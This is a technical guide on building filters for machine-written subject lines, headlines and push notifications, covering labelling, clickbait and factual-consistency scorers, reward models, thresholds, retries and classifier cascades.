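Gmail's guidelines are broader in this respect. They require all senders' subject lines to represent the message accurately, whether or not the sender knew of an inaccuracy. They also forbid "Re:" or "Fwd:" at the start of a subject line unless the message is a reply or a forward. A simple rule can catch violations of this by checking the sender's own records, without a scoring model.

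### A labelling guide for one post

Suppose the full Papillion post reads: "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get the city to allow backyard chickens. You can sign it until Friday, and the council votes next month." (Everything after "try and get" is invented.) Labellers should read each subject line before the post, because once they know about the chickens, they may not notice that a line omits them. They should note the line's tone and anything it seems to withhold, then read the post, correct their first impression if necessary, and decide whether the post supports the line.

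| Subject line | Spam-like? | Clickbait? | Misleading? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition to allow backyard chickens in Papillion | No | No | No | It names the subject and claims nothing that the post does not support. |
| CHICKENS!!! Sign the Papillion petition NOW!!! | Yes | No | No | It shouts and applies pressure, but the subject is clear and people can still sign. |
| You won't believe what Papillion neighbors want to keep | No | Yes | No | It hides the chickens, which are the news. Some neighbours do want to keep something. |
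| Papillion allows backyard chickens | No | No | Yes | It is calm and complete, but the council has not voted. |

Some labellers will also find the third line spam-like because the phrase is so worn, so the form should let them tick more than one fault. Whether the fourth line is misleading depends entirely on the post. If the council approves the chickens next month and a neighbour posts the news, the same words will be an accurate subject line. The training data therefore has to pair each line with its post, or the scoring model will learn to treat "Papillion allows backyard chickens" as misleading whatever the post says.

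## Training the scoring model and checking its accuracy

A company can train a scoring model on labels like those for the Papillion subject lines, on clicks, on deliberately faulty examples written by a language model, or on a language model's judgments. These labels measure different things, and a model that predicts one well can be nearly useless for predicting another.

### What an A/B test measures and costs

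An A/B test decides at random who sees which wording, so a difference in clicks comes from either the wording or luck. But testing takes traffic and time. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) studied 17,681 headline tests from Upworthy, the website that also supplied Jung and An's data. Those tests used 277 million impressions, or showings of a headline, and many went to readers who could have been shown a stronger headline. News also becomes outdated within a day or two, so a slow test can finish after the story is no longer current.

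One of the tests compared three headlines about fracking in New York. A headline about the state's water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions, and one that promised a way to help in under five minutes got 19 from 2,639. A gap of four clicks could easily be luck. The winner, with 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions, called Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking". An engagement scorer trained on this test will learn to reward that exaggeration, so A/B tests can't supply the labels for a defect scorer, however large they are.

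### Click records without an experiment

Most companies also have years of records in which each text went out in only one version. These cost nothing extra to collect, but they are confounded, meaning that something else influenced both the wording and the result. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb listings with "affordable" in the title. These listings may get more bookings because they are cheap, but a model trained on such records could learn to favor the word itself and recommend it even for a luxury villa.

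Loghmani deliberately reproduced the same mistake with answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about university life. Answers posted on Mondays had more votes than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visited early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer long after the voting, so the greeting could not have affected the votes. A language model trained only to imitate these answers wrote "Happy" in 13.7% of its own. When it was also trained to prefer answers with more votes, the figure rose to 21.2%.

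Loghmani tested how useful records of single headlines are for training. One copy of a model was trained to predict click-through rate from a single headline per Upworthy test, and another was trained on the full comparisons. Both were then used to pick the winners of tests they had not seen. AUROC measures how reliably a score ranks the right cases above the wrong ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model trained on comparisons reached 0.82 and the one trained on single headlines reached 0.74. Confounding may not explain the whole gap, because the weaker model was trained on only about 26% as many headlines.

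Confounding can also spoil the check on a model's accuracy. Upworthy's click-through rates rose and fell from month to month, and a model that learned those swings appeared accurate on held-out records because they contained the same swings. Tuning on those records therefore selected a setting that let the model follow its training data too closely, whereas tuning on A/B tests selected a much stricter one. A company that trains on old records still needs some A/B tests to find out what the model has learned.

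A company can estimate a confounder's effect and subtract it before training, but only if the confounder is known and was recorded. Loghmani tried this on simulated results for sports headlines, in which popular teams raised the score regardless of the wording. A generator trained on the raw scores mentioned East Coast teams, the most popular ones, about 1,190 times in 3,000 headlines. After the correction, it mentioned them about 530 times, fairly close to the 466 mentions from a generator trained without the confounder.

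### People and prompted models as judges

Human raters are the natural source of labels for tone, clickbait and misleading claims, but they are expensive. Webis needed more than 190,000 ratings for its Twitter posts. Combining labels from different projects may also work poorly. Mordecki and colleagues point out that researchers agree clickbait manipulates people into clicking, but disagree about which methods count as clickbait.

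People are poor judges of what others will click. Ye and colleagues showed survey participants pairs of Upworthy headlines whose click-through rates differed significantly, and asked which was catchier. Their answers were no more accurate than guessing. A company should therefore ask its raters whether a line is misleading and use an A/B test to measure its popularity.

A language model can also judge texts, given a prompt that defines the fault. This takes no training and costs a small fee per text, but the label reflects only how the model interprets the prompt. Examples in the prompt may help less than they seem to. When Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4 two examples of winning headlines, it picked the winner of a new test 40.0% of the time. When they deliberately marked the wrong headlines as winners in the examples, its accuracy was still 38.8%. GPT-4 apparently learned the form of the task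 from the examples, but little about readers' taste.

Rewording the prompt can also change the judge's verdicts. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, asked models to rank four answers to a request, then reworded the request twice without changing its meaning. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave the same ranking all three times in only 16% of cases. Tidying up a filter's prompt may therefore change which drafts it blocks. The practical safeguard is to have people label a few hundred drafts, then recheck the judge against those labels after every change to the prompt.

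### A scorer trained on synthetic clickbait

Synthetic examples take little effort to produce, and nobody has to label them by hand because the company knows what kind of text it asked for. Aperstein and colleagues trained their clickbait scorer this way. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each Reuters headline once, and a BERT model, the type Kuaishou uses to compare notifications, learned to tell the rewrites from the originals.

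This scorer guides a generator word by word, so it has to judge unfinished headlines. The researchers trained it on every prefix of each headline and gave each prefix the whole headline's label. "You won't believe what Papillion neighbors want to keep" would give about nine training examples, from "You" to the full line, all labelled as clickbait.

Some prefixes appear in the training data under both labels. One Reuters headline began "The White House budget chief expects delay", and its clickbait version began "The White House budget chief reveals shocking delay". After the first five words the model can do no better than 50%, and it should move towards clickbait only at "reveals shocking". The researchers therefore gave short prefixes less weight in training, and they marked complete headlines with a full stop. A filter that checks only finished drafts can train on whole lines alone.

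The researchers set aside a fifth of the Reuters headlines before generating any clickbait, so no test headline had a counterpart in the training data. The scorer's AUROC on this test was above 0.99, which they say is to be expected with such controlled data.

The test is weak evidence of how the scorer would rate real drafts. Every clean headline came from Reuters and every clickbait headline from GPT-4o-mini, so the scorer could have done well just by telling the two sources apart. That wouldn't help in a filter, where the same generator writes both the good and the bad drafts. Plain rewrites by GPT-4o-mini would have exposed the problem, but the researchers chose not to make any. The test also had no mild or doubtful cases.

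The system's output gives some reason for concern. Even with the clickbait scorer on, the system added "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" to the end of a plain headline about a $450 million Pentagon contract. However, the second model was steering the generator towards provocative questions at the same time.

### Clickbait that people wrote

A detector tested on headlines written by people did somewhat worse. In *Click it or Leave it*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) combined the Webis posts with two other public collections, which include headlines from BuzzFeed and Upworthy. Their best detector had an AUROC of 0.969. Its precision (P) was 0.922 and its recall (R) was 0.896, which gives an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), of 0.909.

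The detector turns each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,000 numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds 15 simple measurements, such as the number of superlatives and of words like "you". A longer embedding without the measurements gave an F1 of 0.864, and the measurements alone gave 0.821. So much of the clickbait written by people is recognisable from its surface style, which a language model can easily change. The headline "What Papillion neighbors want to keep" has no "you" and no stock phrase but, like the longer version, doesn't reveal that the neighbors want to keep chickens.

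The score may also overstate the detector's accuracy. Nobody has documented how one of the collections, which has 32,000 headlines, was compiled. If its makers labelled headlines by outlet, a detector could get many of them right by recognising BuzzFeed's house style.

Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, also used synthetic clickbait, which GPT-4o produced by rewriting real news headlines. BERT reached an F1 of 0.91 after training, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.40 to 0.47 with prompts alone. That gap looks too large, because Michaluk and colleagues got 0.84 from the newer Gemini-3 Flash with a few examples in the prompt. Nofar and colleagues' precision, recall and accuracy figures also imply that about half the headlines in BERT's test were clickbait, but only 11% to 16% of those in the prompted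 models' tests. Either the tests differed or the researchers calculated the scores differently, so the results are not a fair comparison.

### Checking a draft against its source

These detectors would probably miss "US reverses foreign drone ban". Catching it requires a factual-consistency checker, a model that takes both the source and the draft as input and estimates whether the source supports the draft.

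Measuring whether a title and its article are about the same thing is not enough to catch a false title. Michaluk and colleagues include the similarity between title and article among their measurements. "Papillion allows backyard chickens" would score well on it because the post about the petition uses nearly all the same words, but the title is false because the council has not voted.

A more careful checker splits the draft into separate claims and looks for support for each one in the source. For example, for the line "Papillion allows backyard chickens after petition", the source post supports the claim that there was a petition but not the claim that Papillion allows chickens. The line might pass if the checker averaged the scores for the two claims, so it should score a draft by its least supported claim.

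The training data should pair the same line with some sources that support it and others that don't. A simple way to test the trained model is to replace a line's source with one that reverses the right answer. If the score hardly changes, the model is scoring the line without using the source.

For a video, the source could be a written description like the one Kuaishou produces, which Bie and colleagues value because people can audit it. Any mistake in the description would then carry over into the check.

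The check for unsupported claims should come before the ranking by clicks. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) proposes this order for push notifications. The generator writes four to eight drafts, a guard removes those with unsupported claims or prohibited content, and a pairwise reward model ranks the rest. The guard would then remove a draft about an invented pop idol before the reward model could rank it highly.

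*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models and prompted judges, gives some idea of how accurate such scoring can be. One part has 475 questions, each with one accurate answer and three that contain errors, some of them planted. LMUnit, a judging model from the company Contextual AI, had the best result among the leading models, picking the accurate answer 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The test only loosely matches a filter's task. It is harder in that the models had no source text to check answers against, but easier in that exactly one answer was always right, whereas all of a filter's drafts may be wrong. A company therefore still has to test its checker on its own drafts and sources.

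### Scoring one text or comparing two

The results at Nextdoor and Kuaishou suggested that good comparisons in the training data matter more than whether the model is pointwise or pairwise, though the two formats suit different decisions. Both can use the loss from the Papillion example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The right answer is whether the text is clickbait for a pointwise clickbait scorer, and which text won the comparison for a pairwise model.

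Detecting a fault calls for the pointwise format, because whether a line is misleading doesn't depend on the alternatives. A pairwise model will rank one line above the other even when both are misleading. It also needs a second text to compare with the draft. This can be the fallback, if the service would otherwise send a template or the opening words of the post. If the service would otherwise send nothing, the company needs a model that judges the draft by itself.

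A model that predicts clicks should compare texts, because raw click-through rates depend heavily on the topic. But a pairwise model's preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Zeng and colleagues describe ranking drafts with a pairwise model as a tournament, in which m drafts need m − 1 comparisons. If the preferences are circular, the winner depends on which drafts are paired. The Bradley-Terry reward model also learns from pairs, but it avoids this problem by giving each text its own score. For most filters, it is sensible to use a pointwise scorer for each fault and then rank the remaining drafts with a reward model.

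### How well text predicts clicks

Ye and colleagues asked several models to find the headline with the highest click-through rate in each Upworthy test. The results on tests the models had not seen were:

| Method | Winner found |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.0% |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, two examples in the prompt | 40.0% |
| OpenAI embedding with linear regression | 46.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on earlier tests | 46.9% |

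These models are from 2024, but a newer model would not necessarily do much better, because many of the tests were nearly tied. Luck partly decided the official winner in those tests, and no model can predict luck from the text. Increasing the training share from 20% to 70% of the dataset raised accuracy only from 44% to 46%.

Jung and An's best models reached about 87% accuracy on tests from the same website, but the models chose between two headlines whose results clearly differed. So clicks are fairly predictable when one wording is clearly better and hard to predict when several are about as good, and both cases will come up when a filter is in live use.

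Ye and colleagues therefore use predictions to speed up an experiment instead of replacing it. Their algorithm, LOLA, treats a prediction as earlier data, so a predicted click rate of 1% might count as 10 clicks from 1,000 impressions. LOLA adds real clicks to this count, and they gradually outweigh the prediction. Meanwhile, it sends more readers to the headlines that could still turn out best. In simulations with Upworthy's data, LOLA did 8% to 9% better than a standard A/B test when there were few readers, and 4% to 5% better when there were many.

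### Borrowing a general reward model

A company without enough tests of its own might download a reward model trained by someone else. On RewardBench 2, the best one picked the right answer out of four 84.1% of the time, averaged across subjects including safety, mathematics and keeping to the question. For most of these questions, nearly everyone would agree on which answer is best.

Preferences about style vary more, and general models handle them worse. For each of 1,097 tasks, Zhou and Li had language models write four sound answers in different styles, then wrote a request to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one request was for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scored 78.4% on RewardBench 2, chose the answer that fitted the request only 49.2% of the time. It ranked the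 right answer higher in 70% of one-to-one comparisons, but a choice counted as correct only if the right answer ranked above all three others.

In these tests, the request stated what the reader wanted. A general reward model used to filter Nextdoor's text has no information that its users dislike marketing phrases or prefer a neighbour's own words. Zhou and Li's texts are all synthetic, so the exact percentages may not hold for human writing. Even so, a general reward model is best treated as a starting point for training on the company's own comparisons.

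### Checks before launch

The most important test uses a random sample of drafts from the generator that the company will launch, labeled by people who follow the written rules. No post should appear in both the training data and the test. Upworthy sometimes tested the same headline twice, so Ye and colleagues had to remove the repeats from their test set.

The sample should also contain clickbait in its natural proportion. The figures from Michaluk and colleagues imply that about half their test headlines were clickbait. Suppose their detector made errors at the same rates on 1,000 drafts of which only 50 were clickbait:

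| | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 45 | 5 |
| Acceptable | 72 | 878 |

Precision would fall from 92% to 38%, so most of the blocked drafts would be acceptable. Fifty bad drafts are also too few to estimate precisely what share of bad drafts the detector misses. If it catches 45 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. It makes sense to collect extra bad drafts for that estimate and to keep them out of the random sample.

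Pairs of lines with nearly equal clicks need a separate test. Nextdoor removed them from its data, so its published accuracy covers only the clearer cases. Some of the remaining errors may not reflect a weakness in the model. In one, both lines appear in the paper as "Mike's Carwash scratched my car", yet the model was tested on picking the one with more clicks.

Mistakes on near-ties lose few clicks for an engagement scorer, but they can be the worst mistakes for a scorer of misleading text. "Papillion may allow backyard chickens" and "Papillion allows backyard chickens" differ by little more than a word, yet they make different claims. A good test set includes many such pairs, each with its source.

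A scorer with good average accuracy can also be inaccurate on some topics. The Skywork model found the right answer in 56% of Zhou and Li's chat tasks but only 42% of their reasoning tasks. A subject-line filter should have separate accuracy figures for topics such as crime, lost pets and items for sale. A scorer trained mostly on sale adverts, where urgent wording is a fault, may block a health alert, where it is appropriate.

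Dialect matters most where the generator quotes people's own words, as Nextdoor's does. A clickbait scorer trained on Reuters and other professional headlines may treat unfamiliar grammar or spelling as a sign of spam. To check, the company can collect drafts that speakers of each dialect have labelled acceptable and compare how many the filter blocks. If it blocks 10 out of 200 in one dialect and 24 out of 200 in another, the difference is probably not due to chance. The company can then score lines with the same meaning written in both dialects, to see whether the wording itself lowers the score or the two groups post about different things.

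## What to do with a draft that scores badly

The company has to decide which scores are too low, because a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't provide a cutoff. When a draft scores below the cutoff, the filter can send a fallback, have the generator repair the draft or write another, pass the draft to a person, or send nothing.

### Why one fixed cutoff fails

The Papillion drafts scored 0.42, 1.30 and 1.90, and the post's opening words scored 1.00. With a cutoff at 1.00, two of the drafts pass. But training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so the model could have scored all four texts two points higher, and all three drafts would pass the same cutoff. The added amount can differ from post to post, and comparisons between lines for the same post can't correct it. For example, a reward model could add two points to every line for posts about crime and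 nothing to lines for posts about lost pets, and still rank the lines for each post perfectly.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested fixed cutoffs with six reward models on chatbot replies that people had rated for helpfulness. For five of the models, a cutoff that kept 30% of one half of a collection kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of a second collection. The second collection may have had better replies, which would justify part of the increase. A company that started covering a new kind of post would also not know how much of a change in the share it kept was due to quality.

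Subtracting the average score of several other drafts for the same post from a draft's score can make selection worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with 12 generated replies per prompt, then kept the top 30% of all replies. These were 0.07 to 0.33 points worse, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the replies chosen by raw score. The subtraction had removed some information about which prompts had good replies. A filter that used this method would favour the least bad draft in a batch even when all the drafts were bad.

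A better reference point is a text the company already knows is acceptable. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a reply good if people would prefer it to a reference, such as a canned "I am unable to answer that question". The probability that people would prefer the draft is σ(r(draft) − r(reference)), so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it. The plain petition line scores 1.30 and the fallback scores 1.00, so the probability is σ(0.30), or 57%. The test is only as strict as the reference. Wang and colleagues used the canned reply to judge harmlessness but not helpfulness, since almost any answer is more helpful than a refusal.

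Rho and Lee's reward model needs no reference text. Its labellers may reject every draft, and its score is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would choose the draft over rejecting everything. A score of zero means even odds, and 2.2 means that about nine in ten labellers would choose the draft. The training data must keep rejections at their natural rate. If labellers see one draft at a time and reject 10%, but an engineer balances the data so that half the examples are rejections, every score falls by 2.2, according to Rho and Lee's formula for the error. A draft that nine in ten labellers would accept then scores zero.

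Labeling single drafts "acceptable" or "unacceptable" also gives a usable cutoff. Comparing subject lines for different posts can too, because it puts all the posts on one scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both texts to answer the same prompt. People could reasonably judge which of two unrelated subject lines is more misleading. Clicks won't work for this because they depend too much on the topic.

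### Sending the fallback

The fallback requires no further generation and can be shown immediately, and the company can know in advance how bad it might be. For an AI headline in Google Discover, the obvious fallback is the publisher's own headline.

Fallbacks need checking too. The Papillion post's opening words cut off before the chickens are mentioned, and other posts open with "Hi neighbors". A template such as "New post from a neighbor in Papillion" is accurate for any post from the town but doesn't describe what the post is about, so readers may learn to ignore it. It makes sense to send the opening words if they pass the same defect checks as a generated line, and the template if they don't.

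### Trying again

Generating another draft makes sense when the first one scored badly by chance, but it is risky when the post is hard to summarise, because each new draft is another chance for the filter to make a mistake.

Suppose 90% of the drafts for one post are bad. The filter misses 20% of bad drafts and blocks 10% of good ones. Let a be the chance that a draft is good and passes, b the chance that it is bad and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all:

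a = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

b = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

s = a + b = 0.27

With one try and a fallback, readers get a bad line 18% of the time. For a bad line to go out on the second try, the filter must first block a draft, which has probability 1 − s, and then pass a bad one. On the third try there must be two blocks first, and so on. Adding up N tries gives a geometric series:

P(bad line sent) = b + b(1 − s) + … + b(1 − s)^(N−1) = (b / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

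As N grows, (1 − s)^N shrinks to nothing and the probability approaches b / s, which is 0.18 / 0.27, or 67%.

| Tries allowed | Bad line sent | Good line sent | Fallback sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 9% | 73% |
| 2 | 31% | 16% | 53% |
| 5 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| No limit | 67% | 33% | 0% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the matching formula for good results, with *a* in place of the first *b*. This formula also holds if the system writes all *N* drafts at once and chooses at random among those that pass.

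In every row, two thirds of the generated lines that go out are bad. Retrying replaces harmless fallbacks with more of these lines. If a good line is worth G more than the fallback and a bad one does harm L, the first try is worth 0.09G − 0.18L on average, which is positive only when G is more than twice L. Further tries multiply that value but can't turn a loss into a gain. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for computer programs that had to pass tests. When a faulty program that passed did enough harm, the best number of attempts was zero.

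A company that looks only at averages may not notice the problem. If half its posts are like this one and 90% of the drafts for the other half are good, then 18% of the drafts that pass on the first try are bad. That share rises to 40% on the second try, because the posts that need one are mostly the hard ones. A filter that looked accurate in a test of first drafts would do much worse on retries.

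A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose a draft needs two votes out of three, and each judge has the error rates above. If their mistakes are independent, only 10% of bad drafts pass, and retrying without limit sends a bad line 49% of the time instead of 67%. But suppose a quarter of the bad drafts are plausible enough that each judge has an 80% chance of passing them, while every judge rejects the rest. Each judge still passes 20% of bad drafts, but the panel passes 22%, and the share of bad lines sent stays at about 67%.

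Iyengar found something like this second case in answers to a set of maths problems, where a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Extra votes make the results worse whenever they increase the pass rate of bad drafts by a larger factor than the pass rate of good ones. That happened on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions.

One retry is probably a reasonable limit for most subject lines, with no retries for posts where most drafts fail. If the filter has already blocked four drafts about a post, a fifth deserves more suspicion than a first draft with the same score.

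### Choosing the best, then checking it

A system can use best-of-N instead of stopping at the first draft that passes. It generates N drafts and sends the highest-scoring one only if its score clears a threshold. This avoids sending the best draft of a bad batch, provided the threshold accounts for N. Because scores contain errors, the highest score tends to overestimate the draft's quality, and more so as N grows (discussed in a later section).

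Rho and Lee raise the threshold as N grows. Take a set of hard prompts on which 90% of drafts score below zero. A single draft has a 10% chance of clearing a threshold of zero, but the best of 16 has an 81% chance. To bring that back to 10%, they solve

F(threshold)^N = F(0)

where F is the share of drafts for hard prompts that score below a given value. For N = 16 and F(0) = 0.9, the threshold has to exceed the scores of 99.3% of such drafts. In their experiment, it rose from 0.26 for four drafts to 0.75 for 32.

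One experiment used a small generator that continued film reviews. A second model simulated the labellers, and positive reviews counted as acceptable. Ordinary best-of-32 with a threshold of zero let through 210 unacceptable texts. A version with a stricter threshold wrote up to two batches of 16, stopping after the first if its best text passed. It let through only 63 unacceptable texts but wrongly rejected 548 acceptable ones, up from 74. That is about three extra wrong rejections for each additional unacceptable text caught, which is worthwhile if the fallback is decent but not if users get nothing. With the threshold left at zero, the two-batch method was 22% faster than writing all 32 texts at once, but it let through 225 unacceptable texts.

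### Rewriting, asking a person or sending nothing

With a rewrite, unlike a fresh draft, the generator can be told why the previous draft failed. "You won't believe what Papillion neighbors want to keep" fails because it doesn't mention the chickens, and an instruction to name them has a good chance of fixing it. In the retry example, suppose such an instruction raised the share of good drafts from 10% to 50%. Then 18% of the rewrites that passed would be bad, compared with 67% of the fresh drafts that passed. But a rewrite can add a new fault while fixing the old one, so it has to go through every check again, and it should count towards the limit on tries.

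People can judge doubtful cases, but not many of them. If a service writes a million lines a day and sends 1% to reviewers who take 20 seconds each, the reviews take about 56 hours of work a day. It makes sense to reserve human review for texts that will reach many readers. One review of a typical Nextdoor subject line, for example, would cover about 600 emails. Rho and Lee suggest that customer-service chatbots could also turn to people, by passing a conversation to a human agent when no reply is good enough.

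When a draft push notification scores badly, sending nothing is often the best choice, since nobody is waiting for it. The company loses a possible visit, but it doesn't mislead or annoy anybody. A chatbot has to reply, so its nearest equivalent is to say that it can't answer.

A reward model can learn when giving no answer is the better choice. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes training pairs for legal questions with source documents attached. Declining to answer is ranked above any attempt when the documents can't support an answer, and below an attempt when they can. The researchers made 1,220 pairs from 100 questions by varying the documents and comparing the quality of the answers. A notification service could similarly include "no notification" among its labelled options.

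### Steering each word

All these options wait until the draft is finished. Guided decoding acts earlier, by using a score to change the generator's choice of each next word. (Language models actually choose tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Yang and Klein introduced a widely used version in *FUDGE* (2021). It relies on Bayes' rule:

P(next word | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text so far + next word) × P(next word | text so far)

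The last factor comes from the generator, and the one before it comes from a classifier that estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute the company wants. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the system divides the products by their total to get probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the generator has written "Papillion neighbors want to keep" and is considering three next words. The attribute is "not clickbait", and all the numbers are invented:

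| Next word | Generator's probability | Chance that the line ends up clean | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 23% |
| chickens | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 63% |
| something | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 14% |

The classifier has to predict how an unfinished line will turn out. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which uses FUDGE to keep a chatbot's language simple, notes that this rules out ready-made classifiers because they were trained on whole texts. This is why Aperstein and colleagues trained their clickbait scorer on the beginnings of headlines.

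Their formula for headlines has a reward as well as a penalty:

log P(next word) = log P_generator(next word) + λ_pos × S_pos − λ_neg × S_cb + constant

S_cb is the predicted probability that the line is clickbait. S_pos is the sum of the scores for devices the user wants, such as a question, minus the sum for unwanted ones. The weights λ_pos and λ_neg set how much each score counts. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

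Aperstein and colleagues describe the clickbait penalty as a soft constraint, and it is very soft at their setting of λ_neg = 1. A word that makes clickbait certain keeps e^(−1), or 37%, of the weight it would have with no penalty, whereas FUDGE would cut that weight to zero. In the Papillion example, with no reward for engagement, the penalty would give "chickens" a 46% chance and "this" a 38% chance, so clickbait would remain quite likely. A larger λ_neg would make clickbait rarer but might make the wording more awkward.

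Their evidence that the steering works is five headlines, each rewritten with and without the penalty. They leave human ratings and tests with real readers to future work. The examples are not very reassuring. With the penalty on, a Reuters headline about a gambling boom during Venezuela's crisis became a "Frenzied Quest for Luck". Another headline reported that the footballer Harry Kane had broken a personal record and that Dortmund had lost. The penalised version asked whether Kane's form could "Breed a New Era of Success" and dropped both the record and the defeat.

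Neither scorer takes the article as input, so the penalty can't detect false claims. Guidance also takes more computation than filtering. If the system scores 50 possible next words at each of 12 positions, one headline takes 600 scores, while a filter on the finished text needs one. Guidance also requires access to the generator's word probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. The company still needs to check the result, so guidance can reduce the number of blocked drafts but can't replace the filter.

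### Cheap checks first

The checks that need the least compute should usually run first. A simple rule can reject a false "Re:" before any model runs, and a small clickbait scorer can reject obvious cases before a large model compares the draft with its source. When there are several drafts, the system can rank them by predicted clicks and run the source check from the top down, stopping at the first that passes. It sends the same line as it would if it checked every draft before ranking. If half the drafts pass, a batch of eight needs about two source checks instead of eight.

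Anthropic's filter to stop its Claude chatbots from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows how much compute the order can save. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one model to score the user's request and another to score the reply. The researchers estimated how much compute it needed by sampling 1,000 real exchanges and counting the text that each classifier would read or write. The model that scored replies wrote no text because it produced a number directly, as a reward model does. A judge that reasons in words before its verdict uses more compute.

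According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that reduced both. A small model screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small model can flag many harmless exchanges by mistake because flagging only sends them to the larger model.

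Their final version replaces the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the numbers Claude has already computed while writing. It costs almost nothing to run and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger model. The table gives the cost of each design relative to their own version of the older one:

| Design | Relative cost of filtering | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
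| Older design, separate models for request and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
| One model that reads request and reply together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the improvement. Moving from the second row to the third cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4, but an updated version of the larger model would have cut them by a factor of three without a cascade. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the effect of the design, because the researchers' version of the older design refused only 0.073%. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of computing costs.

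A cascade's one serious weakness is that the larger model never checks a bad text that the first stage clears. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to catch nearly all known bad examples, as Anthropic's was. Cunningham and colleagues also average the two scores for exchanges that reach the second stage, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The probe's mistakes overlap less with the larger model's than another small classifier's would, so its score provides partly independent evidence.

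*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds. The probe's score settles the cases that fall outside them, and a larger, more expensive language model handles only those in between. For subject lines, a company might pass drafts with a clickbait probability below 0.1, block those above 0.9 and send the rest to the larger model. This method suits subject lines better than chatbots, because wrongly blocking a subject line loses only a few clicks.

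Chatbots also have to score text while users are reading it. Anthropic's classifiers score Claude's reply in small batches as it is written, and a single flag blocks the rest of the reply. The probe uses a running average of its scores so that one odd word doesn't end a harmless reply. A subject line is short, so it's simpler to score it once it is finished.

*Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for the verdict. A late verdict can't protect the first reader, but for a subject line sent to 600 people over several hours, it could still protect most of them.

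### One check or several

The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, tested it with difficult requests and found problems that it didn't think better prompts could solve. *Output guardrails* (2024) describes how the team then chose between several narrow checks and one broad one. Separate calls to a language model for each kind of fault would have been more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. A single call with one combined prompt was cheaper, but the complicated prompt might fail. The team also considered training its own model, which would have needed many examples.

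With a deadline for a live pilot approaching, the team chose to check each answer with a single call to GPT-4o. If an answer failed, the user would get a general message that didn't name the fault. The team worried most about false blocks, which would make the chatbot less useful, and accepted that some faulty answers would get through because the pilot was closed to the general public. The choice was sensible for a pilot, and tests of the combined check had shown good accuracy.

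Separate checks are better for a subject-line filter that runs for years. A tone check needs only the subject line, while a check for misleading claims also needs the source. Separate checks also show which problem a rewrite has to fix. The scorers can be small enough that running three takes little compute. But false blocks add up. If three checks each block 2% of acceptable drafts and their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 6%.

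The filter shouldn't add up the raw scores from separate checks, because a high score on one can hide a failure on another. Wang and colleagues compare a reply that has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities with one that has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Both replies have the same total raw score. If the two judgments are independent, the chance of being good on both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, for the first reply and 45% for the second. A filter can multiply the probabilities like this or require a draft to pass each check.

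## Setting the threshold

If a defect scorer gives the probability that a draft is bad, the company can work out the best threshold from the costs of blocking a good draft and of sending a bad one.

### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a draft is bad, c the cost of a false block and d the cost of a leak. Sending the draft costs p × d on average, because it does harm only if it is bad. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × c, because the company loses something only if the draft was good. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

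(1 − p) × c < p × d

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + d)

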